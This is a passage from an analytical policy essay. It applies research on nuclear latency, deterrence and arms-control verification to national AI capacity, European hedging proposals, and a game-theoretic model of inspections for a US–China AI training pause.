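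These countries are hard to classify because no single type of model is both one they could build quickly and one they are choosing not to build. They can't produce a frontier model quickly, so they have no capacity to hold back. France and South Korea are already building decent models a year or two behind the frontier, and Japan is doing so on a smaller scale. A model six months behind the frontier, which no ally currently makes, might fit better. Even then, cost explains why they haven't built one better than a policy of restraint does.

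The comparison with insurance hedging also fails in another respect. West Germany feared the Soviet Union and worried that the Americans might not defend it. In AI, the supplier is also the main danger, because allies fear that Washington or an American company will cut them off. Cybersecurity could be a closer match. If a hostile state had a model that was very good at breaking into networks, and American companies refused to share the models best able to find the same weaknesses first, an ally would face both an adversary and an unreliable protector.

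A strict agreement would change which states count as latent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which Germany's JUPITER supercomputer could reach in about 29 hours. Germany could therefore break the limit quickly, even though it could not quickly produce a frontier model. Lowering the ceiling makes more states latent with respect to it, and one this low would include most countries with a large public supercomputer.

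South Korea and Japan have a purpose similar to a hedger's, but they are not holding back from anything they could do soon. France is openly building AI capacity. Britain and Germany each have some of the characteristics of a hedger, but it is too early to call either one that.

### The proposal for European AI latency

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, argue that Europe should hedge deliberately, with Japan's nuclear position as the model. They think Europe should be able to build a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access to the best ones, but that it doesn't need its own frontier model. They reject complete independence, which by one estimate would cost $300 billion and take a decade. They also reject relying entirely on foreign models, which they associate with the economist Luis Garicano, because it leaves no fallback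 in a crisis.

They would start with a coalition of willing countries rather than wait for all of Europe. To join, each would need a national centre of expertise in open models. They suggest Mistral for France, the Sovereign Tech Agency for Germany, and an expanded AI Security Institute or Incubator for AI for Britain. The coalition would then need five things:

- a permanent programme that distils and adapts leading open-weight models, as Singapore's SEA-LION project does;
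- shared data and enough computing power on its own soil for serious training;
- people who understand every stage of making a model, from preparing the data to testing its safety;
- government offices that buy open-source systems and practise switching from one model to another; and
- an agreement on what would trigger a full-scale effort.

The third and fourth items are probably the most valuable, because nuclear programmes with good equipment have often failed for lack of skilled people. A ministry that has never changed its AI supplier could find in a crisis that its software works with only one supplier.

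The plan insures against losing a supply and has little to do with military threats. Ward-Jackson and McBride list sudden export restrictions, diverging regulations, and interruptions that affect critical sectors as triggers. The closer nuclear comparison is therefore with states that consider building an enrichment plant in case they can't buy reactor fuel. Such a plant would also bring them closer to a nuclear weapon. Similarly, if Europe could produce a good-enough model for hospitals and tax offices, it would be somewhat closer to producing a model that a future agreement might forbid.

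Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A European government with enough chips could download an open-weight model today and run it on the day the Americans cut off its access to closed ones. Much of its fallback would therefore be a capability it already has, rather than latency. Training its own model would matter later, as the downloaded one fell behind.

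At present this reserve depends on Chinese companies. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of its release, so that governments could run it on their own systems. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the top open-weight model on cyber tasks was also Chinese, though six to seven months behind. If Beijing told its companies to stop publishing weights, Europe would lose its supply of new models to adapt, and its latency would depend much more on training its own models.

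The trigger is the least developed part. Ward-Jackson and McBride want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, which treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all, because they fear paralysis if governments have not agreed in advance what counts as a crisis. But Article 5 lets each ally decide what action it considers necessary, and NATO has invoked it only once, after the attacks of September 2001. The oil-sharing system that Western governments set up in 1974 might be a better precedent because it has a specific threshold. Members could activate it when supplies fell by 7 per cent, but in its first fifty years they never did, preferring to release oil by ad hoc agreement.

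A numerical trigger for AI would be harder to write. Governments could measure how many public services had lost access to a model, but they would struggle to quantify a slow decline in which the Americans sold Europe slightly older models each year. A training run the size of GPT-5's would also take nearly three months on JUPITER after preparation was complete, so a coalition that waited for an undeniable crisis would meanwhile have to rely on models it had already downloaded.

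Most writers who compare AI with nuclear weapons are interested in deterrence or arms control, and the proposal seems to have had little published criticism so far. Someone who shares Garicano's view could fairly object that Europe would do more good by spending the money on using AI widely. Ward-Jackson and McBride reply that the same engineers would be useful in peacetime, adapting models for European companies. That is plausible for the engineers but less so for a training cluster large enough to matter, unless companies rented most of it. The coalition would then need the right to take it back at short notice.

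If Europe adopted the plan, it would fit the claims about purpose and conditions better than any state does today. It would still be an unusual hedger, because it would hold back mainly to save money.

### Gulf hosts and India

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, electricity and growing numbers of chips, but foreign companies operate many of those chips or control their supply. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40 per cent utilization, 35,000 GB300s could repeat Grok 4's training in about five and a half months.

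The Emirates also have some people who could use their chips. An Abu Dhabi institute has trained and published its own models, called Falcon, since 2023, so the country is better placed than Libya was with its centrifuges. But Falcon has never been close to the frontier, and Washington can strongly affect data centres abroad. When it recently tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese customers, data centres elsewhere in Asia were left with spare capacity, Tom's Hardware reports, and Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases.

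Of Narang's types, the Gulf states most resemble sheltered pursuers, whose programmes a great power tolerates because it finds the country useful. The resemblance is limited because the United States tolerated Israel's reactor but did not supply or control it, whereas American companies supply and often run the Gulf's data centres. The Emirates made a similar bargain in 2009, when they gave up enrichment in return for American nuclear cooperation. Both Gulf governments say openly that they want to be leading AI powers. They have only partial capacity, and there is little sign that they are holding back. A strict agreement would make them latent with respect to its limit almost at once, provided they could keep the chips running without American help.

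India most resembles a technical hedger, a state that builds general capacity without facing an acute threat. Its government approved a national AI programme of about $1.25 billion in March 2024. The programme subsidizes access to tens of thousands of chips, most of them in the data centres of private Indian companies, and supports start-ups such as Sarvam that train models for Indian languages. The chips are of several types and spread across many sites, so India could not easily combine them for one large training run.

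India has reasons to worry about losing access to foreign technology. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell it the Cray supercomputer it wanted, and India set up a national centre that built its own supercomputer by 1991. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions, and restored them after Nayara went to court. A larger loss of access is foreseeable, and India would respond by putting much more money into its own AI models.

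India is already training the models it can afford, mostly for reasons unrelated to a crisis, such as serving people who don't speak English. It is not holding back on models at that level, and it lacks the capacity to train frontier ones. Calling it a hedger today would stretch the term about as far as calling it a nuclear hedger in 1950, when it had good physicists and an atomic energy commission but no reactor.

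## Whether latency gives deterrence and bargaining power

In March 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav general, warned other governments that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Yugoslavia had only a small plant for separating plutonium, so a bomb was not imminent. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* treats his warning as an attempt at latent deterrence, discouraging an attack or challenge with the prospect of building a weapon one does not yet have.

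If such warnings work, a hedger benefits from its capacity even in years when it doesn't use it. If they don't, the capacity is only insurance, and possibly bad insurance if it frightens the neighbours. Fuhrmann thinks the warnings work some of the time, and most of his theory is about when they do.

### Three ways to deter without a weapon

The mildest threat is to build the bomb, which Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation. In 1961 President Gamal Abdel Nasser said that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. The Shah of Iran made a similar remark in 1974, which the American ambassador took as a warning to countries such as Israel and Egypt. Possession alone can hurt a rival because it limits what the rival can safely do. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, but trying to depose North Korea's leader would now be extremely risky because North Korea has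 nuclear weapons. Nasser's threat also contained a promise that Egypt would go without the bomb if Israel did. Egypt had no plant that could make fissile material, and the threat failed. Israel probably had its first bomb by 1967.

In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens to build a bomb during a conflict and then use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan, which the Defense Intelligence Agency thought in 1999 could have a bomb within a year. China or North Korea might therefore hesitate to start a long war with Japan. Japan doesn't have to state the threat, since its rivals can infer it. The threat can still deter despite a year's delay, because governments usually consider using nuclear weapons only after a war has gone badly for some time. President Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969, for example, came about four years after the first American combat troops went to Vietnam.

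Deterrence by doubt relies on rivals fearing that the weapon already exists. Before the ground offensive against Iraq in 1991, the coalition commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, worried that Iraq might use a crude nuclear bomb on his troops. Iraq had no bomb, although it had begun a crash programme after invading Kuwait and hoped to finish one by April. This fear did not deter the coalition, which attacked and won the ground war in four days.

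Any deterrent threat needs some harm to threaten, some chance that the state will carry it out, and a believable promise to hold back otherwise. One way to combine these is to say that a challenger holds back if

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H* × *δ*^*t* > *B*

Here *p*₁ is the chance that the latent state carries out its threat if challenged, and *p*₀ is the chance that it does the same thing unprovoked. *H* is the harm to the challenger, *t* is the delay in years, *δ* is a number below 1 that reflects how much leaders discount the future, and *B* is what the challenger hopes to gain. The formula is a simplification and not Fuhrmann's own, but it helps show how his conditions work.

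### When the threat is likely to fail

Fuhrmann sees three main problems, and the first is the delay before the victim could have a bomb. A leader planning an attack may not think that far ahead. One who does may expect to stop the work with sanctions or bombing, or to win before the bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union defeated Poland in little more than a month in 1939. Leaders also discount distant costs. With an annual discount factor *δ* of 0.8, a harm two years away counts for 64 per cent of its full weight, and one ten years away for about 11 per cent. Discounting matters most for the threat to build a bomb, because a nuclear strike would be terrible enough to deter even after heavy discounting.

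Carrying out the threat would also harm the latent state, which would face large bills, probable sanctions and strained alliances, and could make this threat only once. Using the bomb would do it far more harm. Rivals know this, so *p*₁ may be low.

Third, the threat can provoke the challenge it was meant to prevent. If a rival believes that the latent state will build a bomb anyway, *p*₀ is close to *p*₁ and the rival gains little by holding back. It may attack first or start its own weapons programme.

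His three conditions for success address these problems. The state needs a working enrichment or reprocessing plant that its rivals know about. The plant shortens *t*, and its cost suggests that the government is serious. A state with such plants is also harder to disarm because it usually has several sites and can move some of the equipment. Before the Gulf War, the Iraqi scientist Mahdi Obeidi buried centrifuge parts in his garden.

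The stakes for the latent state also have to be high, which raises *p*₁. When Russian military aircraft briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, nobody would have believed that Japan might build a bomb in response. During the Falklands War in 1982, staff at the US National Security Council thought a humiliating defeat would virtually guarantee an Argentine nuclear weapons capability. Argentina lost and never built a bomb, so the forecast was wrong, but a threat can deter if the challenger believes it.

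The last condition is restraint. A state can join the NPT, avoid work on nuclear explosives and refrain from preparing a test site, all of which lower *p*₀. Fuhrmann considers restraint essential for deterring rivals with the threat to build a bomb, and useful for avoiding instability in general. But it weakens deterrence by doubt, because rivals become more confident that the state has no bomb. So a restrained state can hope to deter mainly through the threat to build or delayed attack, while a state racing for a bomb has to rely on delayed attack or doubt.

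*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as particularly well placed. The Netherlands is a surprising choice because a country can be so reassuring that its threat stops being believable. Hardly anyone suspects the Dutch of wanting a bomb, so *p*₀ is close to zero, but many governments would probably doubt that the Dutch would build one even after a serious attack.

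### Rivals' votes at the United Nations

Many leaders have believed in latent deterrence. A secret Brazilian government document of 1978 said that nuclear latency increased the country's political and economic bargaining power. In the early 2000s, North Korean officials showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and told the visitors they had now seen the country's deterrent. These examples are good evidence of what the officials thought, but they don't show that rivals behaved differently as a result.

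Fuhrmann tested that with data on pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. He asked whether the two states' foreign policy preferences, measured by their United Nations votes, became more alike after one of them acquired an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He separated states that were racing for a bomb from those that were not.

His method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in these pairs with the change in similar pairs where neither state became latent. For example, if a pair's voting similarity rises from 50 to 56 after one state opens a plant, while similarity in comparable pairs rises from 50 to 51, the estimated effect is five points, or 10 per cent of the starting level. Fuhrmann used matching and weighting to make the comparison pairs as similar to the others as possible. Even so, the estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had nobody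 built a plant.

The rivals' voting became 8 to 12 per cent more similar for at least six years when the new latent state was restrained, but 10 to 32 per cent less similar when it was racing for a bomb. This contrast fits his theory well, and it also fits Henry Kissinger's prediction that Iran's neighbours would move politically towards Tehran as its nuclear capacity grew.

But similar voting doesn't show which state changed its position. The latent state might be the one making concessions, voting more like its rival to reassure it. Good relations may also partly cause restraint, since a government that expects relations with a rival to improve has less reason to race for a bomb. Matching can account for earlier relations if researchers have measured them, but not for a government's private expectation that relations will improve.

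UN votes are also a poor measure of deterrence. Most concern matters that the two rivals would never fight over, and states that often vote together can still go to war. Iran and Iraq both belonged to the Non-Aligned Movement throughout their 1980–1988 war. The voting result is therefore reasonable evidence that latency can affect political relations, but weak evidence that it prevents attacks.

*Reaping Rewards* (Fuhrmann 2024) also examines fatal military disputes, international crises and American troop deployments. The results on crises are more relevant here. In his talk on the book, Fuhrmann reports that restrained latent states experienced fewer crises and that their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. The US eventually sent more troops to restrained latent states that were its allies. States racing for a bomb deterred conflict much less reliably and faced a significant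 risk of preventive attack. The crisis findings could share some of the problems of the voting results, because governments choose both whether to build a plant and how much restraint to show.

### The case that latency brings trouble

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency invites coercion without producing deterrence. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) had found a substantial deterrent effect. All three studies define latency by enrichment and reprocessing plants, so they probably don't disagree about which states count as latent.

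| Study | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann and Tkach | Being the target of any militarized dispute, 1945–2000 | Latent states nearly 40 per cent less likely to be targets |
| Mehta and Whitlark | Being the target of a violent dispute; facing American sanctions | No significant effect on disputes; more sanctions |
| Fuhrmann | Similarity of rivals' UN votes, 1946–2010 | 8–12 per cent more similar with restraint, 10–32 per cent less without |

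A militarized dispute can be as minor as a threat or a show of force. Violent disputes are rarer, so an effect on them is harder to detect, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that there is no effect. Sanctions are a separate outcome, so both studies could be right if a latent state faced fewer attacks but more sanctions.

The 2015 result also fits poorly with Fuhrmann's later theory. Its data count minor incidents as disputes, and he now thinks latency is unlikely to deter those. If much of the 40 per cent reduction is in minor incidents, something other than fear of a bomb may be causing it.

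Fuhrmann's explanation is that earlier studies didn't separate the conditions in which latency helps from those in which it hurts. If restraint improved relations by 10 per cent and racing worsened them by 20, the average effect would be zero in a sample with two restrained states for every racing one. This could explain why Mehta and Whitlark found no deterrence. Fuhrmann's explanation accounts less well for why the earlier study found deterrence on average, even after accounting for active weapons programmes.

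Another difficulty is that states don't acquire latency at random. Whitlark and Mehta found in their 2019 article that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity drive states towards it more than energy needs do. Many latent states probably expected trouble before they built anything, so comparing them with countries that faced fewer threats could make latency look dangerous even if it helped. Fuhrmann compares each pair of rivals with its own past, which is better, but this doesn't solve the problem if a government builds a plant because it sees a new threat coming.

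The two sides are closer than the 2017 conclusion suggests. In 2019 Whitlark and Mehta wrote that the deterrent benefits "may be overstated" and called for more research. Christopher Ford, a former US official who is sceptical about latency, also concedes in New Paradigms Forum that being close to having a weapon seems to give countries some deterrent capacity.

Iran is the most prominent recent case, and it supports the sceptics. Mehta and Whitlark predicted that latency was more likely to undermine Iran's economy and security than to help them. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani had said that attacking Iran would be foolhardy once it had mastered the fuel cycle. Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026. When the first attack began, Iran had working enrichment plants and faced very high stakes. Fuhrmann's theory can still explain the failure if Iran wasn't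 visibly restrained, and enriching uranium to 60 per cent certainly wasn't a sign of restraint. But American intelligence agencies were saying that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. A theory that depends on restraint needs a way to classify such cases before their outcomes are known.

### How close to the bomb is best for bargaining

Latent states sometimes want a concession from another state rather than to be left alone. Political scientists call it compellence when one state gets another to do something it would prefer not to do. *Leveraging latency* (Volpe, 2023) argues that a state's leverage is usually greatest somewhere in the middle of the path to a bomb, whereas the usual assumption is that leverage keeps growing as the state gets closer.

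His reason is that the state has to make both a threat and a promise credible. With little capacity, it cannot plausibly threaten to build a bomb. When it is close to having one, it can easily make the threat, but other governments doubt that it will stop if they make concessions. As an invented example, *p*₁ and *p*₀ might be 10 and 5 per cent for a beginner, 60 and 10 per cent for a state in the middle, and 95 and 70 per cent for one about to finish. The gap between them, which is how much a concession reduces the chance of a bomb, is then 5, 50 and 25 percentage points. Leverage can therefore fall while capacity is still rising. Volpe thinks it peaks roughly when a state becomes able to produce fissile material.

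North Korea is one of Volpe's cases. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, and in the spring of 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, from which it could have separated plutonium for several bombs. It had a reprocessing plant, so the threat was serious, but it could also still freeze the reactor and the plant and let inspectors watch them. In October 1994 it agreed to such a freeze, and in return the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors and, until the first was ready, 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. North Korea tried to bargain this way again in the 2000s, when it was much harder to believe that it would stop. It won a promise of fuel aid in 2007, after its first nuclear test, but that deal had collapsed by 2009. This fits Volpe's argument fairly well, though North Korea clearly still had some leverage in the 2000s.

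Nuclear latency works well as leverage against great powers because they strongly oppose the spread of nuclear weapons and usually prefer negotiation to war. Their allies can use it too. In the 1960s West Germany used American fears of a German bomb to drive a hard bargain over its security.

Fuhrmann disagrees with Volpe about how difficult reassurance becomes. He thinks a state able to make fissile material can still signal restraint, for example by complying with the NPT and doing no weapons work. Japan's case supports his view, since few governments see a Japanese bomb as inevitable. The disagreement matters less for a state like North Korea, which had already lost most of its credibility.

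Any historical record of leverage also has a selection problem. Governments tend to make threats when they expect them to work, and a capable state may get what it wants without threatening anyone. Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that the debate over threats by nuclear-armed states has not dealt adequately with this problem. It probably also affects studies of latency, where many of the threats are only hints.

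### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

All of this evidence is nuclear, so we can only infer how it applies to AI. The threat to build carries over if the resulting model would hurt the rival. Under a restraint agreement, the United States could warn China that it would resume large training runs if China did, and China could make the same threat. Nasser made the same kind of threat with much less equipment to carry it out. Losing a lead or facing a model that was useful in war could hurt either country. But a rival has little to fear from a state far behind the frontier that threatens to train a model the rival has had for a year.

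The nuclear version of this threat is often hard to believe because building a bomb is so costly. In AI, the promise to hold back may be harder to believe than the threat. A state's companies would like to train better models for commercial reasons, so resuming could be profitable as well as a punishment. That makes both *p*₁ and *p*₀ high, and a rival that expects the other side to resume anyway gains little by complying. But a government that believes larger models could escape human control would see resuming as a risk to its own safety, so its promise would be easier to believe and its threat harder.

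Europe's proposed "good enough" model would work differently. A fallback for European hospitals would do Washington little harm, but it would reduce the leverage Washington could gain by cutting off their access to American models. Deterrence theorists call this denial, because it reduces what the challenger can gain (*B*) rather than adding a punishment. Denial avoids some of the problems of latent deterrence, since Europe would not have to convince anyone that it would carry out a damaging threat, or promise not to carry it out if access continued.

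The threat of delayed attack transfers poorly from nuclear weapons to AI unless the state can train and use the model before the conflict ends. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 145 days on 100,000 chips, whereas the Gulf War lasted about six weeks from the first airstrikes. A large data centre is also a fixed target that needs a great deal of electricity, and it would be hard to hide. The threat would be more plausible if the state already had a model that needed only a few more weeks of training.

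A cyberattack is probably the best threat for a latent state to make, because a model that can break into networks needs no missile and could be used on the day it was ready. However, the best American models already complete most of the steps in a simulated attack on a company network. A state with such a model already has that capability, so using it would be ordinary retaliation rather than latent deterrence. A latent state would have to threaten something worse that nobody had yet seen. Hiroshima showed everyone what a bomb could do, but a rival could reasonably doubt what a model that had not yet been trained could do. The likely damage would also be smaller than a nuclear strike's, so the delay while the model was trained would weaken the threat more than a similar delay weakens a latent nuclear threat.

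Doubt about a rival's capabilities carries over most easily from the nuclear case to AI. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not which models are stored inside it. Companies already keep finished models to themselves for months, and a secret government project might hide one for longer. Even a rival that knew a model existed might not know how capable the model was. A state could therefore benefit from rumours of a powerful model without having trained one.

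The same secrecy would make it hard for an honest state to prove that it had no such model. Its rivals might keep building, or consider a preventive strike, because of a capability that didn't exist. Doubt might also fail to deter, as it did in 1991. A government relying on doubt would need its rivals worried enough to hold back but not so worried that they acted first, and it would have little control over how worried they were.

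Latent AI capacity seems to give a state less bargaining leverage over an ally than nuclear latency does. The United States has long opposed new nuclear arsenals, even among its friends, which gave West Germany something to bargain with. But it has been willing to sell advanced chips to friendly states that openly want to build their own AI. If South Korea threatened to train a better national model, Washington might lose some sales but would have little reason to offer a security concession. South Korea would probably get more attention by threatening to buy Chinese models and chips, which wouldn't require any AI latency.

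## How latency changes the incentive to comply or to cheat

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to stop training more capable models, and both have kept their chips and engineers. Each government's own latency is a good reason to keep complying, because it could resume training quickly if the agreement collapsed. A country with 100,000 chips and an experienced team could be training again within weeks, whereas a country that had sold its chips might need years to rebuild. Keeping the spare capacity therefore makes signing less risky.

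The same chips and engineers make cheating easier. A government starting from nothing would have to buy chips, build a data centre and hire researchers without its rival noticing, while a government with latent capacity only has to hide what some of its existing chips are doing, perhaps for months rather than years. Coe and Vaynman (2019) similarly argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the more proficient a state is in nuclear technology, the more closely others have to monitor it, because a secret weapons programme would be more likely to succeed quickly.

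A government will therefore tend to value its own latency and worry about its rival's. The agreement's survival then depends largely on whether each side would discover a breakout in time to respond. Gan, who calculated how long a follower would need to overtake a paused leader, also built a game-theoretic model to work out how likely discovery must be for the agreement to survive.

### A game of pausing and cheating

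In the game, two countries, a leader and a follower, have agreed to pause and have paid for inspections. Each then chooses whether to comply or to keep developing AI in secret. Gan gives a country's survival a value of 1 and full strategic control over AI a further 4. The countries split that control equally if both pause or both develop AI. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Gan sets the chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value at 10 per cent if neither country develops AI, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do.

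| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout (*T*): it advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation (*C*): both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Open race (*R*): both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting (*S*): it pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Economists call this ordering a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, the country gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Without inspections, both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

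Inspections make it riskier to cheat on a rival that is complying. Suppose inspectors uncover a breakout at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the rival has a response window of *w* months. The chance that they find nothing in that time is e^(−*mw*). A cheater gets *T* if they find nothing. If they do find the breakout, the rival restarts and both countries get *R*. Cheating does not pay if

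e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* ≤ *C*

Subtracting *R* from both sides gives e^(−*mw*) × (*T* − *R*) ≤ *C* − *R*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the inspections needed for deterrence:

*m* ≥ ln((*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)) / *w*

With these payoffs the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so a leader that can restart at once has a 12-month window. Deterring a breakout then requires a detection rate of 0.383 / 12 = 0.0319 per month, or an average of 31 months for inspectors to find one.

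Inspections also have to be worth their cost to both countries. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each of them than an open race, and Gan sets the cost of inspections at 27 × *m* for each country. Neither will therefore accept an *m* above 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, deterrence works only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time shrinks during the pause as both countries add chips, and it falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. Until then, both countries can do better by accepting inspections and complying than by racing. At month 18, inspections strong enough to deter cheating would cost each country 1.46, just under the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. At month 24 they would cost 1.80, and both countries would rather race.

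Latency affects both how long the follower takes to catch up and how much of that time the leader can use. A follower with more chips catches up sooner, and a leader that keeps its chips and staff ready loses less time to restarting. If the leader needed two months to restart, cooperation would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. An agreement that made both sides mothball their training clusters would therefore slow the cheater and the victim, and its net effect would depend on which it slowed more.

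### How many breakouts inspectors would catch

At 0.0319 findings a month, inspectors would catch only about 32 per cent of breakouts in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a government's payoff would be 1.5 lower than from cooperating if it were caught, and only 0.7 higher if it got away with it. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time.

A government that feared for its survival would probably want better odds. To keep a cheater's chance of success at the start of the pause to 10 per cent, inspectors would need to make ln(10) / 12 = 0.192 findings a month, about three and a half times the most either country would accept. Even at the highest rate both would accept, inspectors would have a slightly less than even chance of catching a breakout in time. The agreement therefore depends mostly on each government believing that the other makes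 roughly these calculations, and only partly on stopping cheaters.

The result also shows only that cooperation is possible. If each government expects the other to advance, its best choice is to advance too, even after both have signed an agreement and paid for inspections.

Gan says he invented the payoffs, and no evidence guides his values for survival and strategic control. Changing them can move the dates a lot. If strategic control were worth 8 instead of 4, the countries would need a window of about 8.9 months, and cooperation would end around month 11. If inspections cost twice as much, they would need 13.8 months and could not reach an agreement. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the countries play only one round. False alarms would make agreement harder, while the prospect of many future rounds could make it easier. The 18.9-month figure helps show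 how the model's parts interact, but it does not forecast how long a treaty would last.

### Whether the victim would restart

The agreement relies on the threat that a country that discovers cheating will resume its own development. That country then chooses between an open race, worth 1.0, and waiting, worth 0.6. Restarting recovers half of the strategic control, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 given a 60 per cent chance of surviving the race. It also adds 0.6 in development costs and 20 percentage points of risk to the country's survival, which lowers the payoff by another 0.2. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the threat is credible.

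A government that thought a race much more dangerous might not restart. In the scenario Gan used to calibrate his model of AI development, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The control the government recovered would then be worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is less than the extra development costs alone. A cheater could expect the victim to keep waiting, so inspections would not deter it even if they uncovered every breakout. In his simulation, safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4.

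With a milder risk, such as a 28 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible from the beginning, but a pause prevents so little harm that neither country will give up much for it. At the same inspection cost, the agreement can be supported for only about 0.1 months. The agreement therefore requires governments to fear a race enough to value the pause, but not so much that they would let a cheater win rather than restart.

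Latency lets the victim of cheating restart quickly, but doesn't affect whether it dares to. For a government that fears AI itself, sanctions or sabotage might be a more believable response than a race, though the game includes neither.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman doubt that money usually limits inspections, because monitoring typically costs very little compared with arming or war. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear safeguards worldwide. Baker estimates, in what he calls back-of-the-envelope calculations, that inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less. If they are right, the cost of visiting known sites would rarely stop a deal between the United States and China. A larger budget doesn't help much in finding hidden sites, however, if inspectors have no idea where to look.

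In their view, the main obstacle is what else inspectors might learn. They model a state that could arm itself and another that wants to make sure it doesn't. The inspections have to be open enough that inspectors would probably detect cheating, but not so open that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces. If detecting cheating requires more openness than the monitored state can safely allow, no deal is possible. If openness carried no such danger, their model would always allow a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could let inspectors go everywhere. Gan acknowledges that his game leaves out this security risk. Including it would lower the most that either country would accept, and might lower it by more than the financial cost does.

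The great powers ran into this problem between the world wars. In the Washington and London naval treaties, they limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and usually stood in an open shipyard. They could not do the same for air forces, since factories could switch from airliners to bombers and spies could not easily tell which a factory was preparing to make. France wanted inspectors, but Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it didn't want other governments to find out.

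Negotiators can sometimes reduce this problem by designing inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union be able to inspect each other's missile sites anywhere and at any time, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections of its own factories. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, it proposed regular access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that its generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections, so better equipment was only part of the reason for the agreement.

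### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections throughout the 1980s. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. Inspectors visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, about twice a year and found all the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors did not visit. Iraq also built an undeclared plant at Tarmiya to separate isotopes with large magnets, a method the United States had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and later published much of. Coe and Vaynman note that American intelligence also missed the programme's size and progress.

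Iraq's case suggests that latency is not the main thing that makes cheating attractive. Iraq had little latency when it began its weapons program, and after nearly ten years it had only about a kilogram of slightly enriched uranium. That should have made it fairly easy to deter. With Gan's payoffs and a response window of ten years, a rate of one finding every 26 years would be enough to deter cheating. But the inspectors' chance of finding an undeclared plant was close to zero, so the long window was of little use.

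Iraq's crash programme of 1990 fits the argument about latency much better. Iraq already held highly enriched uranium, legally and under inspection, in the fuel for its research reactors. It planned to extract this uranium for a single bomb, doing much of the work between inspections. Inspectors accounted for the fuel in November 1990, and the bombing that began the following January ended the project. The legal stock would have let Iraq skip most of the slow, conspicuous work of enrichment, and inspections twice a year might have been too infrequent to catch the diversion in time.

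By 1996, after the Gulf War, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes, but it still had people who knew how to restart them, and it planned to do so once sanctions ended. Their knowledge would have made a new programme quick, so the United States demanded more intrusive inspections. The suspect sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of a security service that had concealed weapons work and guarded him personally. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors out even when he had no weapons to hide. American officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence of guilt.

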